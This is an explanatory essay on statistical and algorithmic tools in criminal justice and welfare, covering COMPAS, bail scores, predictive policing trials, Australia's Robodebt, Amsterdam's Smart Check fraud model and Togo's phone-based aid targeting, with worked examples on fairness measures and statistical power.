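The best-known argument about race and risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company replied that a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true. Suppose that police rearrest 60 per cent of the people whom a tool flags as high-risk and 20 per cent of those it does not, whatever their race. In a group of 1,000 people with 400 rearrests, the tool flagged 500, including 200 of the 600 who were not rearrested, a false positive rate of 33 per cent. In a group of 1,000 with 300 rearrests, it flagged 250, including 100 of the 700 who were not rearrested, a rate of 14 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain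 that, except in highly unusual circumstances such as equal rearrest rates, no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. A court therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants, even if it has more data.

### The case for scores

Judges who decide without a score are often inconsistent. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same officer made the same ruling 76 per cent of the time, while two different officers agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. A points table at least treats the same facts the same way, and a defence lawyer can read it. According to Law360, an interim report found that bail decisions in Dane County were more consistent when scores were used.

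The most optimistic numbers come from a simulation that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018, using bail decisions in New York City. They found that judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they estimated that a machine-learning model could cut crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent, or instead cut incarceration by up to 41.9 per cent, while reducing racial disparities in either case. The data don't show how jailed people would have behaved if released, so the researchers inferred this for some of them from the behaviour of people released by more lenient judges, which they could do because New York assigns cases to judges at random.

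These results are compatible with Dane County's. In the simulation, the algorithm replaced the judge and decided whether to jail people. Jail stops most people from missing a hearing or committing a crime outside, so it removes nearly all of the predicted risk, as closing a restaurant does. Dane County's commissioners were choosing between a signature bond and a deposit that many people could pay, and prediction is much less useful when the action is that weak. American courts use advisory tools, which the trials tested, and have not adopted the kind of system that the simulation supports.

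Supporters also point to places where courts adopted the PSA and released more people without more crime. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* describes one such case, in which a larger share of defendants went home before trial and there was no sign that more of them missed hearings or faced new charges. But most of the change came at a stage before anyone had completed the PSA report, so the rest of the reform was mainly responsible.

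### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the practice of using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, identified 47 examples, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS. They describe seven flaws that they think engineering cannot easily fix, and conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids them. In the version published in 2024, they argue that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

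Evidence from Dane County supports several of Wang and colleagues' warnings. One is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the 5 per cent estimate is a clear example. They also warn that life events are hard to predict, and that a model may fail in places unlike those that supplied its data. The PSA's designers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues note that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. A flag for violence there will mostly mark people who are not dangerous.

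The critics' argument is weakest on what happens after a court rejects a score because its developer has not justified it. The decision goes back to officers who may agree with each other barely half the time, and nobody asks them for a similar justification. The critique also targets automated decisions, but judges often overrule the PSA. The Dane County trial found neither the benefits that supporters expected nor the harms that critics feared.

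No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, though Coston and Kawakami (2022) had already proposed a gentler approach in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. Agencies would work through a list of questions about each tool, including whether its data and its target measure what the agency cares about. All four researchers who wrote the critique later worked with two of the Dane County statisticians, Kosuke Imai and Eli Ben-Michael, on the paper by Liu and colleagues about connecting prediction with intervention.

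*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) supports the critics with a different argument. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical rules make better judgements than experts, and the paper objects that "better" here means better on average. An expert may spot exceptional cases that a rule cannot, but this counts for little in an average. The objection is fair, although governments that handle thousands of cases have good reason to care about averages. In Dane County, the score did not beat the judge even on average.

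Imai and others from the trial team have since proposed a different kind of score in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). It divides defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would reoffend either way, those who would reoffend only without it, and those who would reoffend only with it. A risk score does not distinguish people whom bail would stop from people who would reoffend regardless. A triage score would assign a value to each combination of person and decision, including a penalty for needless bail, and so would come much closer to determining which action to take.

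The researchers tested the idea on a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in Utah. Judges there decided from written files without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain everything the judges had seen, and unrecorded impressions of a defendant's manner could not distort the comparison. Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA, while Dane County's judge had been more lenient. Showing the Utah judges the PSA raised the share of people released without cash bail from about 18 to 24 per cent. Whether this was an improvement depended on how much weight the researchers gave to the cost of bail, to new crimes and to needless bail. They have not built a triage score for any court to use.

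## Forecasting where crime will happen

Police departments have used risk scores for places as well as for defendants. Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, so that departments can send patrols there first. It extends hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on the few streets where crime has been most common. In a 2026 overview, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, ranked the evidence for hot spots policing among the strongest in criminology. Most large departments already have maps of recent crime, so a forecast is only useful if it predicts future crime better than those maps do.

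### How the forecast works

The best-known program, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and a local university around 2010. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), describe the version that they tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The software divides the map into boxes 150 metres square and calculates an expected crime rate for each box *n* at time *t*:

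$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate. Each earlier crime in the box, at time *t<sub>n</sub><sup>i</sup>*, adds an amount that fades at the rate ω. On average, each crime sets off θ further crimes, since a burglar who succeeds in a street may well come back.

In an invented example, a box usually has one burglary every 50 days, a rate of 0.02 a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. A burglary this morning adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. After a week the rate is down to 0.03, and after a month it is almost back to normal.

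The software re-estimated these quantities every day using only the past year's crime reports, and marked the twenty highest-scoring boxes in each police division. In Los Angeles it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers visited the boxes when they had time between calls and decided for themselves what to do there. The software predicted crime but did not estimate whether a patrol would prevent any. It had no data on where officers had been, so it could not identify which patrols worked.

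### Los Angeles and Kent

The Kent trial tested only the accuracy of the forecasts. Each day the software and a police analyst each marked the same number of boxes on a map, and the researchers counted the crimes that occurred inside them. Officers had neither map. The researchers ran a similar test in one Los Angeles division, on days when officers did not have the map being tested.

| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
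|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software was clearly better than the analyst, probably in part because it moved its boxes less. In Southwest, 62 per cent of its boxes were in the same place a month later, compared with 3 per cent of the analyst's. The analyst tended to move boxes to where the latest crimes had happened. Still, more than 95 per cent of Southwest's crimes happened outside the software's boxes.

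The Los Angeles field trial covered three divisions and 510 division-days between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a division's officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, based on a comparison of days with more and less patrol time. When officers had the software's map, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes they spent in the boxes. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. With the analyst's map, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

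The experiment randomised only which map officers got, not how long they spent in the boxes. On days with more crime, officers have more calls to answer and less time to patrol the boxes, so crime would be lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols had no effect.

Comparing the days by their random assignment avoids this problem. Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 without it. Southwest's published counts leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they are not comparable. Across Foothill and North Hollywood, crime was 1 to 2 per cent lower with the software, with a margin of error of roughly 9 per cent either way. The software may have helped a little, but the trial did not establish that it did.

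Two of the paper's seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on its board of advisers, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for the police forces that took part. These ties were a good reason to want independent trials, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

### Shreveport

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model and tested it from June to December 2012. The research organisation RAND evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). Once a month, the model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized square, using the season, past crimes, juvenile arrests and calls about disorder. Squares above 40 per cent appeared in orange on a map, and those above 60 per cent in red.

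Three randomly chosen districts got the forecast maps, and three similar ones kept ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send them. Property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011, but chance could easily produce that difference. RAND found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime, though the trial was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 30 per cent.

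The department also did not fully carry out its plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the marked squares, but they never did. One command, which ran two of the districts, had officers stop people for minor offences and ask about property crime, while the other concentrated on drugs. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to about 400.

In the first four months, when effort was highest, property crime in the first command's districts fell 35 per cent more than in the comparison districts. The difference did not last, and RAND warns that it may have been due to chance. If it was real, the extra effort could explain it as well as the maps could. RAND's researchers saw officers look at a new map and say they already knew where the hot spots were.

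### Philadelphia and statistical power

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways for police to use crime forecasts. A program called HunchLab picked three areas, each about the size of a city block, in every district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers randomly divided twenty districts into four groups of five. One group had no forecasts. In the other three, officers were told about the areas at roll-call. Two of these groups also had a car dedicated to the areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

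The first phase, in the summer of 2015, dealt with property crime. The researchers counted crimes in the boxes and the squares around them, because officers could not patrol a single block without driving through its neighbours. Property crime was 31 per cent lower in the districts with marked cars than in those without forecasts, and slightly higher in those with unmarked cars or roll-call briefings alone. None of these differences was statistically significant. A second phase, on violent crime, was even less informative because the comparison areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months.

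A fall of 31 per cent sounds large, but the trial had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. In the five districts without forecasts, the areas that the software would have picked had 68 property crimes in 90 days. If marked cars really prevent 31 per cent of crimes, five similar districts with marked cars should have about 47, or 21 fewer. But crime counts also vary by luck. For rare and independent events, the typical chance variation in the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum:

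$$\sqrt{68 + 47} \approx 10.7$$

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least about twice this size, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about one time in twenty. Here the threshold is 21 crimes, which is also the expected difference. The observed difference would fall below it by chance about half the time, so the power is about 50 per cent.

The real power was even lower because the districts differed, with between 8 and 22 crimes in each comparison district. The study's range for the effect of marked cars runs from 73 per cent fewer crimes to 78 per cent more. If marked cars prevent 10 per cent of crimes, the power would be below 10 per cent even with identical districts. Reaching the usual 80 per cent would take about 22 times as many crimes, or more than five years of patrols at Philadelphia's rate. More precise forecasts are even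 harder to test, because smaller boxes contain fewer crimes.

The practical gain would also be modest. Preventing 21 crimes with five cars on eight-hour shifts for 90 days would take about 170 car-hours per crime. No group had marked cars patrolling places chosen by an analyst, so even a clear fall in crime would have been better evidence for the patrols than for the software.

### How patrols change the data

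*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the point that an earthquake model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere. But police find some crimes only where they patrol, and those crimes then enter the records used to make the next forecast.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a simple model to prove that allocating police by recorded crime can distort patrols. Each day one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record in each. Suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. If the records start out equal, both neighbourhoods are at first equally likely to be visited, and B gains about 11 new records for every 10 in A. B then gets slightly more visits, which produce still more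 records. In the long run all the visits go to B, although dividing them in proportion to crime would give it only 52 per cent. If the two crime rates are equal, the split depends on the initial records and early luck, and collecting more data does not correct it.

Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, and both reflect the true crime rates, the formula gives B about 54 per cent of visits, which is nearly right. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself with data from Oakland, California, its forecasts seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many resident reports.

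They also propose a correction, which is to discard more of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A and 10 per cent to B, the department keeps one in ten of the crimes discovered in A and nine in ten of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal and officers discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, the department keeps 9 from each. The correction works only if some patrols keep going to B, as Greece's border programme deliberately tested some low-risk travellers. HunchLab varied its boxes a little in Philadelphia, but only because officers elsewhere had found it boring to return to the same ones.

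The evidence that feedback distorts real forecasts comes mainly from simulations. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol with Oakland's drug-crime records and found that it would repeatedly send police to minority and low-income neighbourhoods, far out of proportion to estimates of drug use. PredPol's developers replied in 2018 with arrest data from the Los Angeles trial, which showed no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when police used the software's map and days when they used the analyst's. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that this comparison did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use. It would also miss any bias the two maps shared.

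The type of crime matters too. Police find most drug crime by looking for it, whereas victims often report burglary and car theft, the crimes forecast in the Los Angeles trial. But victims don't report every crime. In a simulation of Bogotá that Semsar and colleagues describe, districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates justified.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that ordinary hot spot maps caused feedback as well. The PredPol model was generally fairer and more accurate over the period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. A department that replaces the software with its old maps may therefore still have the problem.

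Feedback can also draw patrols away from boxes where they prevent crime. When crime in a box falls, so does its score, because the model cannot distinguish a safe street from a well-guarded one. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of crimes when officers did not have its map and 3.9 per cent when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected patrols to lower this share, though a drop of that size could be due to chance. They suggested adding patrol times and locations to future models.

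### Chicago's list

From 2012, Chicago's police scored people instead of places. Their Strategic Subject List gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for the predicted chance of shooting someone or being shot, and by 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract the department's attention. According to the R Street Institute, RAND evaluated the first version and found that it did not reduce gun violence. People on the list were more likely to be arrested but no less likely to be shot. The city ended the programme in 2019, and its inspector general criticised the unreliable scores and the consequences people faced for arrests that never led to a conviction.

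### Which forces still use forecasts

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 an analysis of about 23,600 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched a reported crime. The low match rate alone doesn't show that the predictions were useless, because even a box with twice its usual risk, like the one in the burglary example, would have no crime on 24 days out of 25. A fairer test would compare the software's hits with those of an ordinary crime map.

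The R Street Institute finds that stand-alone forecasting products in the United States have largely given way to prediction features in broader police software. SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's clients and includes forecasting in a wider set of tools. Some agencies still target individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

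Britain is moving towards using more AI in policing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example of hot spot prediction. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* includes crime hot spots among the applications that British forces are piloting or already using. In June 2026, the government launched a national centre to develop, pilot and expand police AI in England and Wales (Walker-Smith, *PoliceAI*, 2026). The campaign group Open Rights Group puts the planned investment at £115 million, which also covers tools such as administrative software and facial recognition.

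Despite this interest, there is little good evidence. A 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found only six that were randomised, tested in the field and checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. The R Street Institute is more hopeful about risk terrain modelling, which looks for features that attract crime, such as vacant buildings and liquor stores. Evaluations in several American cities found less crime where police and their partners acted on these maps. Unlike forecasts that only mark an area on a map, this method identifies problems officials can act on, such as a vacant building the city can board up. But the evaluations tested the maps and the remedies together, so they do not show how much the maps alone contributed.

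## Benefit debts, fraud checks and eligibility

Australia's Robodebt scheme left very little to anyone's judgement, whereas officers using a police forecast still decide whether to visit the marked box and what to do there. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared welfare records with tax records, calculated how much it had apparently overpaid people, and demanded the money back. The calculation followed a fixed rule and involved no prediction or learning. The scheme's aim was to save money, and in its 2015 budget the government expected it to recover A$1.5 billion.

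The welfare agency had been matching these records since 2004. Each year it found about 300,000 mismatches between what people had told it and what employers had told the tax office, but it had staff to investigate only about 20,000. Robodebt removed most of the manual work by making recipients prove that they owed nothing, and by late 2016 the government thought it could send out 20,000 notices a week. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips that were years old. If they didn't reply, the system used an average instead.

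### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only a total for each job. The system divided that total evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which could be the whole year.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other 13. The rules let her earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and then take away 50 cents for each further dollar. She earns nothing while she is claiming, so she is entitled to every payment. But her employer has reported A$26,000 for the full year, and the system computes

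$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

dollars a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100. The system therefore concludes that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and sends her a bill for A$5,850. She owes nothing.

With the right dates from the employer, the system would have got this case right, but it would still have failed for anyone whose hours varied within a job. The debts were based on the assumption that people's incomes were stable, which the government's own data contradicted. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives figures from the social services department for 2010–11 to 2018–19. Only about 5 per cent of people on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year, and among young people on youth payments it was under 3 per cent. Most of the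 others had at least some fortnights when their income was more than A$200 away from their average.

### What Robodebt cost

*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each on average. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million.

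Money collected counted as success in the scheme's accounts, whether or not people owed it. By September 2019 the agency had spent A$606 million on Robodebt and collected A$785 million. A Senate committee saw a conflict of interest, because the department collected more when people found it harder to prove what they had earned.

The national ombudsman recommended in April 2017 that the department evaluate the scheme properly before expanding it. The government carried on until November 2019, when it accepted in court that it could not lawfully base debts on averages alone. The following year it settled a class action and, as the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records, decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging. A court approved the settlement in 2021, including the repayment of about A$751 million.

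The royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". She also found that officials had rushed the scheme, shown remarkably little interest in whether it was legal, and given little thought to how it would affect people on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) is a separate investigation of six people she referred to it.

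The inquiry's findings led to a second round of compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Some people pursued under the scheme went without food, and some died by suicide. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

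Robodebt is weak evidence against optimisation, since officials chose the rule and no program searched for a better one. But a program designed to maximise recovered money might well have produced the same rule, because false debts raised that total as effectively as real ones.

### Unemployment claims in Michigan and Colorado

A fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency failed in a similar way. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system, introduced in 2013, led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. Claimants who sued alleged that it also spread a worker's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated fraud findings and found no fraud in 93 per cent of them. Michigan's mistake was worse in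 kind than Australia's, because it treated a mismatch in the records as evidence of dishonesty.

People also make many mistakes when they run benefit systems. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 per cent of food stamp denials are incorrect. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of payments that American states made on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent.

Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on a more cautious use of AI, meant to make decisions on unemployment claims faster and more accurate. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator has to ask both of them follow-up questions. One language model suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift, and a second drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator picked. The adjudicator could edit or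 delete any question and still decided the claim.

The researchers tested this in a randomised trial on real past claims. Adjudicators who used the tool liked it and wrote much better questions than those in the historical files, but adjudicators in the control group, who had no AI, did just as well and just as fast. Without that control group, an agency would have had good grounds to buy the tool. Perhaps the control group took more care because they knew they were in a trial. The tool may have made different adjudicators' work more alike, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on who gets their file. A better model might also do more, because the models had to run on the department's own computers to protect claimants' data, which ruled out the strongest commercial ones.

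### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used an algorithm to profile families for risk and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or migrants' children, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. These figures come from *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025), a French translation of their article for MIT Technology Review. The article was part of a joint investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw into Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to avoid a repeat of the scandal.

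When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, staff check the application for problems and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to a meeting and visit their homes unannounced. A city official told Braun and colleagues that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It forecast that this would spare 125 people a year from investigation and save €2.4 million. The city thus expected greater accuracy both to save money and to benefit honest applicants.

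The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", rather than whether it was fraudulent. This label came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had applied it subjectively, so the model was partly learning their habits. It used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff could see why an application had scored highly. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

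The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stresses that the algorithm was only advisory. One employee checked each flag, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. This protected applicants from automatic refusal, but less so from unnecessary investigation, the harm the city most wanted to reduce.

### Choosing a measure of bias

To test for bias, the city compared the model's mistakes across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version, converted below to figures per 1,000 applicants in each group.

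| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against foreigners by the measures in the third and fifth rows, and against the Dutch by the measure in the fourth. The same conflict between measures arose over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, in the third row, because it wanted every group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations.

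The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The human process was biased against women and, apparently, Dutch nationals, but the model was worse overall.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 600 Western nationals, of whom 270 (45 per cent) were investigation-worthy, and 400 non-Western nationals, of whom 240 (60 per cent) were. The overall rate is 51 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and Amsterdam's formula may differ in detail from the common one used here.) If nationality and the label were unrelated, 306 of the Western nationals would be investigation-worthy, so each of the 270 gets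 a weight of 306/270, or 1.13. Each of the 240 gets 204/240, or 0.85. Cases that were not investigation-worthy get weights of 0.89 for Western nationals and 1.23 for non-Western nationals. In the weighted data both groups have a rate of 51 per cent, and the model gains much less from facts that merely reveal an applicant's nationality.

On the old applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. The model also seemed about 20 per cent better than staff at picking out applications that needed checking. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and only by one measure. Wrongful flags became more common among full-time parents relative to other people, and the gap in the fourth row of the table grew.

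### The pilot, and why the city stopped

In 2023 Smart Check screened about 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be correct. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants now more likely than foreigners.

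The model prompted too many investigations because more than half of the cases in its training data needed investigating, whereas staff ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. For example, a model might catch 70 per cent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 450, and about 78 per cent of those flags are correct. If only 70 need investigating, it flags 235, and only about 21 per cent are correct. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off for flagging an application.

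The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If equal numbers of men and women applied and the model wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22 per cent gap means about 110 were women and 90 were men. By the square-root rule from the Philadelphia trial, that difference would typically vary by about 14 through chance alone, so a gap of 20 people would not be statistically significant. A city that wants to test fairness for several groups needs many applicants or a long pilot.

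It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with staff. Braun and colleagues write that a person examined every application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model with. The city's register describes an employee checking the applications the model had flagged, which would not show what staff would have done with the others.

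In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city councillor responsible for welfare, ended the pilot. He told the council that he would have found it hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such large biases. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was growing. By then the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had wanted to stop much earlier. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop age and some other facts from the model, but the council still withdrew from the project in March 2022. It objected that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had advised the city informally, questioned whether a government may judge citizens by data on past behaviour. A fairer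 model would not have resolved either objection. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible to prevent completely and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

However, the city went back to a human process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked Braun and colleagues why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The objection has some force, since the model was reweighted to reduce bias and the caseworkers had no equivalent correction. Still, the model had to outperform the caseworkers to be worth its cost, and it didn't. Although Smart Check never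 learned from its own results, the city acted on them within months, before the system reached most applicants, whereas Australia took almost three years to act on complaints about Robodebt.

### Phone data and emergency cash in Togo

Unlike Smart Check, which selected people for investigation, Togo's system selected people with low estimated wealth to receive money. During the pandemic the government launched Novissi, which sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones. The government had no register of household incomes, and a door-to-door survey would have been slow and dangerous. For rural areas it worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of researchers, who described the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

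They first used poverty maps based partly on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative areas). To find the poorest people within them, they surveyed several thousand phone users about their living standards and trained a model to predict the answers from phone records, such as patterns of calls. The model then scored other subscribers, and those whose predicted consumption fell below a cut-off qualified for the cash. The objective was claimants' welfare, and predicted consumption was the proxy for it.

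Aiken and colleagues measured success by exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the programme missed. Their phone method made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographic alternatives that the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. If a geographic method missed 60 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between 47 and 58. The phone method made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than methods that need a full register of households. Togo had no such register in 2020, so the geographic alternatives were the relevant comparison, but a country with time to prepare would do better to build a register. The phone method could also miss people who had no phone.

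A later randomised trial by the same researchers found that the cash improved recipients' food security and mental health. It compared people who got cash with people who did not, so it measured the effect of the money, not of the targeting. Phone data had helped find poor people, but when the researchers applied machine learning to phone records alone, they could not detect these gains. If officials had relied on phone data to correct Novissi, they might have concluded that the payments were useless.

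### What ranking can do when help is scarce

Better targeting does not create more money, and in Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, this becomes the main point. Moon and Guha compare two ways to share out scarce help. Under strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until nothing is left, and draws lots in the category where it runs out. Under weighting, each category *i* gets a fixed share of the *B* available places. With weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and *n<sub>i</sub>* people in the category, each person's chance is

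$$P_i = \min\left(1, \frac{w_i B}{n_i \sum_j w_j}\right)$$

Both methods can treat two social groups very differently even if the agency ignores group membership, because the groups may be distributed differently across the categories. In an invented example, 1,000 homeless people are split equally between groups A and B, and the top category contains 150 people from A but only 50 from B.

| Method | Places | Chance for A | Chance for B | Gap | Ratio |
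|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 600 | 65% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| Strict ranking | 100 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| Weights of 60 and 40 | 100 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5 points | 1.7 |

When the city cuts the number of places from 600 to 100, the gap between the groups stays at 10 points, but A's members go from slightly more likely to get a place to three times as likely. An official who monitors only the gap would notice no change. Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for help feel the ratio rather than the gap. They base this on earlier ethnographic work and didn't survey anyone about it, so it is a plausible interpretation, not a finding.

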